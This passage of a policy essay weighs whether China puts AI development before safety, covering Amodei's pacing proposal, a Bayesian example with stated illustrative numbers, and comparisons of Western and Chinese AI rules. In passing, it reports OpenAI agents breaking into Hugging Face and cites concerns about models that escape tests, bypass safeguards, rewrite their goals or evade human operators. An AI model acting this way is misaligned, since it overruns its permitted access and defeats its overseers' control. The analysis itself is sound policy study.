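Chinese advisers discussed the speed of AI more directly in December, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal summarises a South China Morning Post report on the forum. By then Altman had also published an essay, and Amodei had written a second one, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for laws including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Much of the discussion in Hong Kong was about recursive self-improvement, and the panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with it.

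Gao Wen, a government adviser who argued that "Development is paramount", would restrict only systems that exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's speed limit would instead control how quickly companies use AI to build better AI. A laboratory could use models that stayed within their limits and kept their goals to design a far more powerful successor every month, and Gao's rule would not obviously apply until one of the successors exceeded its limits or rewrote its goals.

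Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that even the developers of the most advanced models might fail to predict when a system will break through its limits. If they fail, a regulator who follows Gao's rule and restricts only models that exceed their limits may act too late. Gao could reply that good testing would reveal the problem, but China does not yet require such tests for frontier risks.

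Gong Ke, who compared AI safety with civil aviation, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. His complaint about vested interests is reasonable, since Amodei and Altman run companies that would gain from rules their smaller competitors could not afford to follow. But market forces are a poor safeguard, because competition is one of the main reasons developers hurry. His call for evidence is stronger, and he proposed gathering it by requiring companies to report AI incidents. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from such reports, and mandatory reporting would be useful whichever side is right.

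Gao, Gong and Xue do not speak for the government. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee, Gong runs a research institute, and Xue is a university dean who advises the State Council. The people Global Times quoted were commentators and researchers, and although the newspaper is Party-run, its editorials do not set policy. Only Guo gave an official reply to Amodei's proposal, and he said the least about speed. The forum is useful evidence of the official mood because it shows what respected advisers think they can say in public, but it does not show that the government has made a decision.

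### Two explanations for the refusal

People who believe that Beijing puts development first can point to how little interest Chinese officials showed in slowing down on any terms. Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had already said in June and July that safety might require a slower pace. Zhuang and Sheehan found that these statements got some coverage in Chinese media but prompted no official response or major policy debate. Officials did not publicly take up the idea that summer or suggest a fairer version in September, which suggests that the wording of Amodei's essay was not the only obstacle. Mint reported that senior executives at Chinese AI companies have generally not called for a slowdown either.

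Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times opinion article, explains the lack of interest differently. Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement, he writes, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they think it is a long way from escaping human control. Policymakers seem to agree, and on this account they refuse to slow down because they see no crisis yet. They might choose differently if they thought one was near. That makes the refusal weaker evidence about Beijing's priorities, because a government can care a lot about a danger and still misjudge when it will arrive.

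The other explanation is that Beijing rejected an offer designed to keep America ahead. Amodei's own statements strongly support this. He promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and wanted democracies to have as large a lead over autocracies as possible. In the hostile article *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China".

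Amodei's company, Anthropic, had been asking for the same thing for months. In July it urged tighter export controls to extend the American lead (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). That month Amodei also said his main concern was that authoritarian governments might build stronger models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*). Anthropic argued in a policy paper that tighter controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this lead would help its efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

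Given all this, Beijing would have little reason to expect an equal bargain. Even a slowdown that bound both countries equally would tend to preserve America's lead, and tighter chip controls would widen it. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that China sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and was not receptive to a pause on American companies' terms. The gap is also small enough to be worth closing. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent.

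The two explanations are compatible, and the replies of autumn 2026 can't fully distinguish between them. The demand for chip controls explains the anger well. Officials had not responded to the summer's calls and reacted only to a prominent essay that named the Chinese Communist Party as the main rival. But the demand doesn't explain why nobody in authority suggested a slowdown without chip controls. The simplest explanation is that China's leaders don't want to slow down while their companies are behind, and that Amodei gave them an easy way to refuse without discussing the dangers. This is moderate evidence for the development-first view, but it gives little indication of what Beijing would do if Chinese companies caught up, or if a Chinese model caused a serious accident.

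### What Beijing might have accepted

Beijing has not publicly made a counter-offer, so any list of acceptable terms is an inference from what officials and advisers have said elsewhere.

| Measure | Signs that Beijing could accept it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging reports of AI incidents | It agreed to a channel for this in September | No shared definition of an AI incident |
| Banning AI-assisted biological weapons | TC260 already lists such misuse as a danger | Developers can't recall open-weight models |
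| Placing outside evaluators inside companies | Officials plan outside checks on companies' own assessments | The current system has no independent supervisors inside companies |
| Limiting the speed of self-improvement | TC260 warns of it, and Gao would restrict systems that rewrite their goals | Nobody can measure it from outside |
| Pausing frontier development | None from officials | It would preserve the American lead |

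The measures near the top require little of China, and it might want them even if the United States did nothing. Those at the bottom depend on each country trusting or checking the other. The New Indian Express compares them with nuclear treaties. The test-ban treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions, which other countries could not detect from a distance, and the SALT agreements limited missiles because satellites could count them. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

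The newspaper also describes a mathematical model of a two-player AI race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the advantage the winner gets, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader may pause while the other races to catch up. Amodei worries about the last outcome. In the model, cutting the trailing player's chip supply does not end it, but it does end when that player comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought.

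A two-player model leaves out companies, voters and allies, and it predicts what the trailing player would choose. Chip controls can still limit how fast that player can go, which is largely why Amodei wants them. But if the model is roughly right, good evidence of danger would do more than export controls to change Beijing's mind. That fits Chan's account that Chinese policymakers aren't worried about a crisis because they think it is far away.

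Beijing has held companies back before when it thought the rules weren't ready. Ámbito reports that in 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its regulation on generative AI, and released several major products only after it took effect that August. The government accepted this delay despite fast-moving competition from American companies, though mainly to address risks it already took seriously, such as political content.

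Officials have started to describe frontier models in similar terms. On 1 September, eleven days before Amodei's essay, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for special attention to models that can escape test environments, bypass safeguards and attack real systems. A new rule that delayed such models until they passed a test would slow frontier development without anyone agreeing to an American plan.

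Beijing might also have offered more on safety in return for chips. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) argues against that trade, because making AI safe takes sustained effort and a government that does it as a grudging concession won't do it well. Amodei's second essay also favours talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". Washington's own policy is softer. By July it was allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers with a 25 per cent surcharge, though in quantities that an American official called trivial. Chinese negotiators may therefore hope to get more chips through ordinary trade talks, without giving up anything on safety.

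### A dialogue with no known meeting

The United States and China agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Sheehan hoped it would pursue a modest goal he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep developing AI and reduce its risks for its own reasons, while the two exchanged methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading a human operator. He suggests that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Washington should probably want even its adversaries to have it.

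In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments again announced an AI dialogue, along with a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his second essay. But neither body is known to have met by early December, and the Free Press Journal describes the status of both as unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

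Either government could be responsible for the delay, so it isn't good evidence that Beijing lacks interest. Beijing also can't cite the channel as evidence of action until someone has used it. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong proposed that the two sides start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report.

Agreeing on which incidents to report could take some time. American officials would probably think first of incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face. Their Chinese counterparts, using the broader idea of *anquan*, might also want to report floods of automated political rumours or the use of foreign AI products to collect Chinese data. A short list limited to models that escape their tests, attack outside systems or help someone make a weapon would avoid most of that argument. TC260 and the American companies have already described incidents of the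 first two kinds in similar language.

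## How much AI Plus proves about China's priorities

AI Plus is strong evidence against the claim that China puts AI safety first, but weak evidence against the claim that China stresses safety more than the West does, because Western governments also want their economies to use more AI. Sceptics often cite AI Plus in reply to both claims.

### Putting safety first and stressing it more

A government that puts safety first chooses safety when it conflicts with growth, so a reader can judge China's priorities without comparing it to other countries. The State Council set numerical targets for AI adoption but none for safety, and it never told officials when to stop a project. Such a government might still want AI in its factories, but it would probably have made a faster rollout depend on passing some test.

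The reversal claim is a comparison between China and the West. Beijing could rank growth above safety and still give safety more weight than Washington does, so testing the claim requires knowing what Western governments and companies did over the same period.

Colville's verdict, "China first, not safety first", therefore addresses only part of the praise in the Nature op-ed. The op-ed compared China with others, and Colville conceded some of that comparison. In his China Media Project article, he called the Trump administration's approach to AI a retreat and wrote that many frontier companies had abandoned promises they made at international summits. China could lead by comparison without being especially careful.

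If China put safety first and no Western government did, the reversal claim would also be true. But the reversal claim could be true even if China puts growth first.

### An example with invented probabilities

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief, compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

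If a safety-first government would issue a plan like AI Plus with probability 0.2, and a development-first one with probability 0.9, then the plan should lower a 50 per cent belief that China puts safety first to about 18 per cent. Out of 200 possible Chinas, 100 of each kind, 20 safety-first ones and 90 development-first ones would issue the plan, so 20 of the 110 that issue it are safety-first.

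For the reversal claim, suppose China would issue the plan with probability 0.8 if it stresses safety more than the West does, and 0.9 if it doesn't. Seeing the plan would then lower a 50 per cent belief that China stresses safety more only to about 47 per cent (0.8/1.7).

Both results depend on the starting belief and on the ratio between the two probabilities. That ratio is about 0.22 for safety-first and 0.89 for the reversal, and a ratio of 1 would leave the belief unchanged. Replacing 0.2 and 0.9 with 0.1 and 0.45 would still give 18 per cent, because the ratio would be the same.

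| Belief before AI Plus | Belief afterwards that China puts safety first | Belief afterwards that China stresses safety more than the West |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 5 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 18 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 47 per cent | 78 per cent |

Someone who was 80 per cent sure that China puts AI safety before development could reasonably be undecided after reading the AI Plus directive, while someone equally sure of the opposite would have little reason to change their mind.

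The 0.2 depends on what counts as a plan like AI Plus. A safety-first government could easily promote AI for crop breeding or factory inspection. It would be less likely to aim for a 90 per cent penetration rate that includes agents without a matching safety condition. A reader who finds 0.2 too low and uses 0.5 would end at 36 per cent instead of 18.

The 0.8 depends on how many of the possible Chinas that stress safety more than the West would also put safety first, since those would seldom issue the plan. Suppose one in seven would, and that it issues the plan with probability 0.2 while the other six each do so with probability 0.9. The average is then 0.8. If half put safety first, the average would be 0.55, and belief in the reversal would fall to about 38 per cent.

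So the two calculations suit different readers, because one person can't use all these numbers at once. Someone who gives the reversal a starting probability of 50 per cent and accepts the one-in-seven assumption has to give a safety-first China a starting probability of about 7 per cent, a seventh of the 50 per cent.

The manufacturing plan, the AI Plus passages of the Five-Year Plan and Chongqing's targets all carry out the leadership's choice to spread AI, so it would also be a mistake to count them as separate evidence. Treating three such documents as independent would lower the estimated probability that China puts safety first to about 1 per cent, far lower than a single choice can justify.

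### Western governments promote adoption too

Western governments have not left the spread of AI to the market. If they had, the 0.8 would be too high. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes how Trump began his second term by cancelling a Biden order that required basic safety reporting. In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". In it, the administration aimed to remove barriers to innovation and cut red tape, and told agencies to take references to misinformation, diversity and climate change out of federal safety frameworks.

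The plan's section on adoption calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. The Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* promises that AI can "revitalize our factory floors" and energise small firms, language that would fit easily into a Chinese work report. American officials also promote AI abroad. In CSIS's *Experts React*, one contributor calls the Action Plan's scheme for exporting complete packages of American AI innovative but underfunded. Hajdari describes a July 2026 cable in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to advertise American AI products as the best available and to call building rival systems from scratch a waste of time and resources.

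Britain published an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, with fifty recommendations for building computing capacity and getting AI into public services and businesses. The European Union followed in October 2025 with its Apply AI Strategy, which encourages companies and public bodies in about ten sectors to consider AI first when they have a problem to solve. The EU also wants 75 per cent of companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, compared with the State Council's target of 70 per cent. The EU target is a looser measure of AI use, because a firm that runs its accounting software in the cloud can count towards it without using any AI.

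The plans aren't identical. Chinese local officials expect promotion for following national signals, so a Chinese target probably changes more behaviour than a European one. The American drafters also included measures against frontier risk that the State Council left out of its directive. They recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks, fund research on controlling AI, and require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Comparing the adoption plans therefore gives China no advantage on safety and may put it slightly behind, so the example uses 0.8 rather than 0.9 for a China that stresses safety more than the West.

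### Western rules on frontier models

Binding rules are a better comparison, and the result depends on which Western government China is compared with. According to Sheehan, China has built the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations over the past four years without dramatically slowing innovation. The US federal government has no similar rules for chatbots.

The U.S. federal government relies on voluntary cooperation to oversee the most capable models. A June 2026 order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Scientific American). According to the Hoover Institution, Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious version the month before because it "could've been a blocker" to American development. The signed order states that it must not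 be read as a licensing system.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe them:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop them from hacking
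- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes the company fix problems.

Trump called the pact "morally binding", and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the companies agreed to have an internal team and an auditor by the end of 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

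The Accord is much like the commitments that seventeen Chinese companies made in December 2024. In both cases, companies promised good behaviour with the government watching and no legal penalty, and none of the Accord's four layers names a capability at which a company must stop. The Accord's outside auditors are a real advance on the Chinese text if the companies hire them. Federal agencies can also use older laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has opened an investigation of several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify.

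Some US states and the EU have gone further. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe, including Chinese companies, to evaluate the models they develop, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Neither California nor the EU requires a government to approve every frontier model before release, but both impose legal duties about frontier risk, and China had not yet imposed any on its own developers.

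The US federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Reason's *Donald Trump Tries To Override State AI Regulations via Executive Order* (2025) reports that Trump's December 2025 order created no national rules, and that both AI optimists and pessimists reacted as though it would hold back state regulation. People who say that China has overtaken the West in regulating AI can fairly cite this. Their case is good if they compare Beijing with the White House, but much weaker if they compare it with Brussels or Sacramento.

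Observers disagree about which country's officials worry more about AI. Kulacki thought Chinese leaders were more concerned about governing it than American politicians were. An article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, says that American officials and researchers "obsess over safety" and AGI while Chinese policymakers care far more about rapid adoption. Both can be partly right, because AEI's description includes researchers and Kulacki compares only politicians.

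### Companies compared with companies

Comparing one country's government with the other country's companies is a common mistake, and it doesn't show whether Beijing puts AI development before safety. Chinese regulators look strict beside a careless American start-up, while Anthropic looks careful beside a Chinese city that subsidises AI agents.

Among companies, the evidence favours the West. METR's list of published frontier safety policies included no Chinese developer. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said the same year that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Such pauses cost money and delay work, so they are more persuasive than promises. But OpenAI stopped after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so its pause is evidence of an unusually serious problem as well as of caution.

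Engineers at Chinese companies reacted with suspicion to the calls for a slowdown. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026), a Brazilian report, quotes Zhang Xuanming of Alibaba's Qwen team, who wrote that a pause is manageable for people who already have resources but not for those still building their careers. Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax, asked why Americans always get to set the game and change its rules. These were personal posts, not company policy. The two engineers objected that a pause would be unfair and did not say that the dangers were imaginary.

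Their complaint has some merit. The leading company can pause and keep its lead, while a company several months behind may lose its customers if it pauses. The trailing company's models may also be less dangerous, which gives it less reason to pause. A fairer comparison would pair Chinese developers with Western companies that are also behind the leaders. In that comparison, the missing safety policies are stronger evidence than the missing pauses, because METR's list includes several companies nowhere near the frontier.

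| What to compare | China | West | Who stresses safety more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government plans for adoption | AI Plus | American, British and EU plans | Little difference |
| Rules for chatbots and companions | Assessment and filing before launch | No general federal rules in the US | China, compared with Washington |
| Binding rules on frontier risk | None by December 2026 | EU, California | The EU and California |
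| Frontier safety policies of companies | None on METR's list | Most leading developers | Western companies |
| Pauses by developers | None reported on this scale | OpenAI, Anthropic | Two American companies |

### Whether spreading AI lowers frontier risk

The best defence of China is that, even if all of this is true, AI Plus may have little to do with the worst dangers. Putting today's models into factories and hospitals is different from racing to build superhuman ones. A chip used to inspect car parts isn't training a successor to the world's best model, so a government that favours spreading existing AI may lower the risk from frontier models.

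Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, makes the most careful case that Beijing is not racing toward AGI. The AI Plus directive does not mention AGI, as Sheehan noticed, and the 2017 national plan mentions it only once, in passing. When Chinese officials use the term (通用人工智能), they generally seem to mean general-purpose AI. After the Politburo used it in 2023, a People's Daily article explained the term by contrasting it with AI that can do only one task.

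Chan also lists three things he would expect Beijing to do if it were sprinting towards AGI:

- import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could
- take over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and pool their computing power
- tell its laboratories to stop publishing their best models, so that rivals could not use them.

Beijing had done none of these by February 2026. Officials could still be running a secret programme, but Chan points out that Chinese institutions discuss AGI quite openly. State-run laboratories in Beijing and Chongqing have general AI in their names, and nobody has stopped company founders from talking about AGI.

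Others report the same emphasis. A Chinese expert told Kulacki that there is some interest in AGI but that it does not drive Party policy, though this is one unnamed person's account. Gong Ke told a Davos panel that the government understands the importance of AGI but puts more emphasis on spreading AI, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. Sheehan quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote that the next stage of generative AI is "application scenarios", not AGI.

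If they are right, diffusion could make the world safer. Chinese laboratories would have fewer chips for training, American companies would lose an excuse to hurry, and wide use might expose faults while models are still limited. Singer suggests that Western governments treat China's rapid adoption as an experiment and learn from what goes wrong. A government worried about superhuman AI might then choose a policy like AI Plus, and the 0.2 in the example would be too low.

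Chan gives three reasons for Beijing's lack of interest in AGI. Chinese policymakers doubt that today's methods will produce AGI soon, they don't think that whoever builds it first wins everything, and they see AI as a powerful general tool, like electricity or the internet. A government with these views isn't holding back out of caution, and it could speed up once its doubts disappeared. Arcesati partly disagrees, writing that for the Party leadership AI is unlike any other general-purpose technology, and that Beijing treats it both as a global public good and as "the ultimate weapon in international competition".

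Scarcity could also explain China's focus on diffusion. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency, adoption and robots partly because American export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible to match American spending on computing. Sheehan's investment figures support this. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, while companies outside China raised around $100 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2025. A country in that position would probably choose diffusion whether or not it cared about safety.

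Chinese companies train frontier models, whatever the State Council emphasises. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants to go beyond AGI to superintelligence that improves itself. Premier Li Qiang invited the founder of MiniMax, who also talks about reaching AGI, to a meeting in early 2026, so the Party has not treated such ambitions as an embarrassment. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American work. That estimate supports Chan's view that China is following more than leading, but a six-month gap leaves little time to prepare for a dangerous ability.

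Diffusion may help build more powerful models. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Z.ai chief executive Zhang Peng describes giving an AI "brain" hands and feet so that it can act in the world, then training it further on the results. On this theory, factory robots would also produce training data. If Zhang is right, AI Plus would speed up frontier development as well as the use of existing models.

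Open release also complicates Chan's argument. It makes a secret state race less likely, so it is reasonable to take it as a sign that Beijing isn't racing. But it also makes misuse more likely, because nobody can recall a published model.

Heavy use of agents has its own dangers. Brookings describes a phone by ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant can operate apps by itself, and a Huawei system in which agents deal directly with other companies' apps. If hundreds of millions of people own such phones, one flaw in a popular model could cause unauthorised payments or leaks on a very large scale. Factories that rely on the same open model could all fail at once for the same reason. Switching agents off would also be disruptive once hospitals and city governments could not work without them. These accidents would probably be less catastrophic than losing control of a superhuman system, but they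 could happen with models that already exist.

Beijing does recognise some of the dangers of diffusion. According to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, worries about unemployment have risen sharply over two years, and the Party now also worries about how anxious people are about losing their jobs. That concern has more to do with social stability than with frontier risk.

The strength of the defence depends on which danger a reader fears most. Someone who mainly fears a race to superhuman AI should regard AI Plus as fairly good news and America's spending as worse, but someone more afraid of terrorists with open models, or of millions of badly secured agents, should not. In either case, AI Plus is weak evidence of how strongly Chinese leaders stress safety, because leaders can choose a less dangerous policy for reasons unrelated to safety.

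### Which evidence tells the most

Evidence helps answer this question if a government that cared a lot about safety would have acted differently from one that did not. The common kinds of evidence rank as follows by that standard, from weakest to strongest.

1. **Speeches and declarations.** They cost little and can serve other purposes. Colville quotes an official interpretation of China's safety framework, which says it should "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. Sheehan makes the same point about diplomacy. American officials can't simply believe Chinese counterparts who say they take a risk very seriously, though detailed talks often reveal whether the other side has thought about it. Speeches do give the reversal claim some support, because American leaders stopped making similar ones in 2025.

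2. **Adoption plans.** They count heavily against a safety-first China, as the example shows. They tell a reader little about the reversal claim, because most large governments have one.

3. **Binding rules.** Companies have to spend money to obey them, so they are harder to fake than speeches. But a government can regulate to protect its own power or to make the public trust a product, and regulation does not always slow an industry. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, observes that Beijing regulated AI and Chinese companies then took off. The most useful rules to compare are those aimed at frontier risk, where the EU and California are ahead.

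4. **Safety budgets.** Money and staff for testing dangerous abilities have few other uses, so they would show real concern better than most rules do. The trouble is that few governments or companies publish comparable figures. What is known favours the West, since CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own in October 2025, while Britain has an institute that tests models.

5. **Conduct when the goals conflict.** Here a government or company has to give something up, so its choice shows what it values more.

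Speed and caution have openly conflicted in only a few cases, and the record is mixed. Washington chose speed when Trump withdrew his first draft order and when he acted against state laws. Beijing chose caution when it restricted AI companions and speed when it let cities subsidise OpenClaw after a security warning. Two American companies accepted a disadvantage by pausing. Colville adds that Chinese provinces have often sacrificed safety to meet central demands, citing officials who ignored environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s and basic safety protocols during the zero-Covid campaign. This history concerns local officials more than the leadership, but local officials carry out AI Plus.

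There is no public case yet of Beijing deciding whether to hold back a Chinese frontier model that failed a test for dangerous abilities. Such a decision would be better evidence of its priorities than adoption targets are. The closest comparison so far is whether Beijing will keep allowing open release of Chinese models. Colville thought a reversal impossible, because Xi had promised deeper open-source cooperation at the November 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, but it also mentioned reports that Beijing might limit exports of the most advanced ones.

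If those limits come, a ban that applied only to foreigners would suggest that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese know-how, and by Chan's test it might even be a sign that China had joined the race. A rule that also stopped downloads inside China, and took effect when a model failed a test on weapons or cyberattacks, would be much harder to explain without a concern for safety, because it would slow the adoption that AI Plus is meant to speed up.
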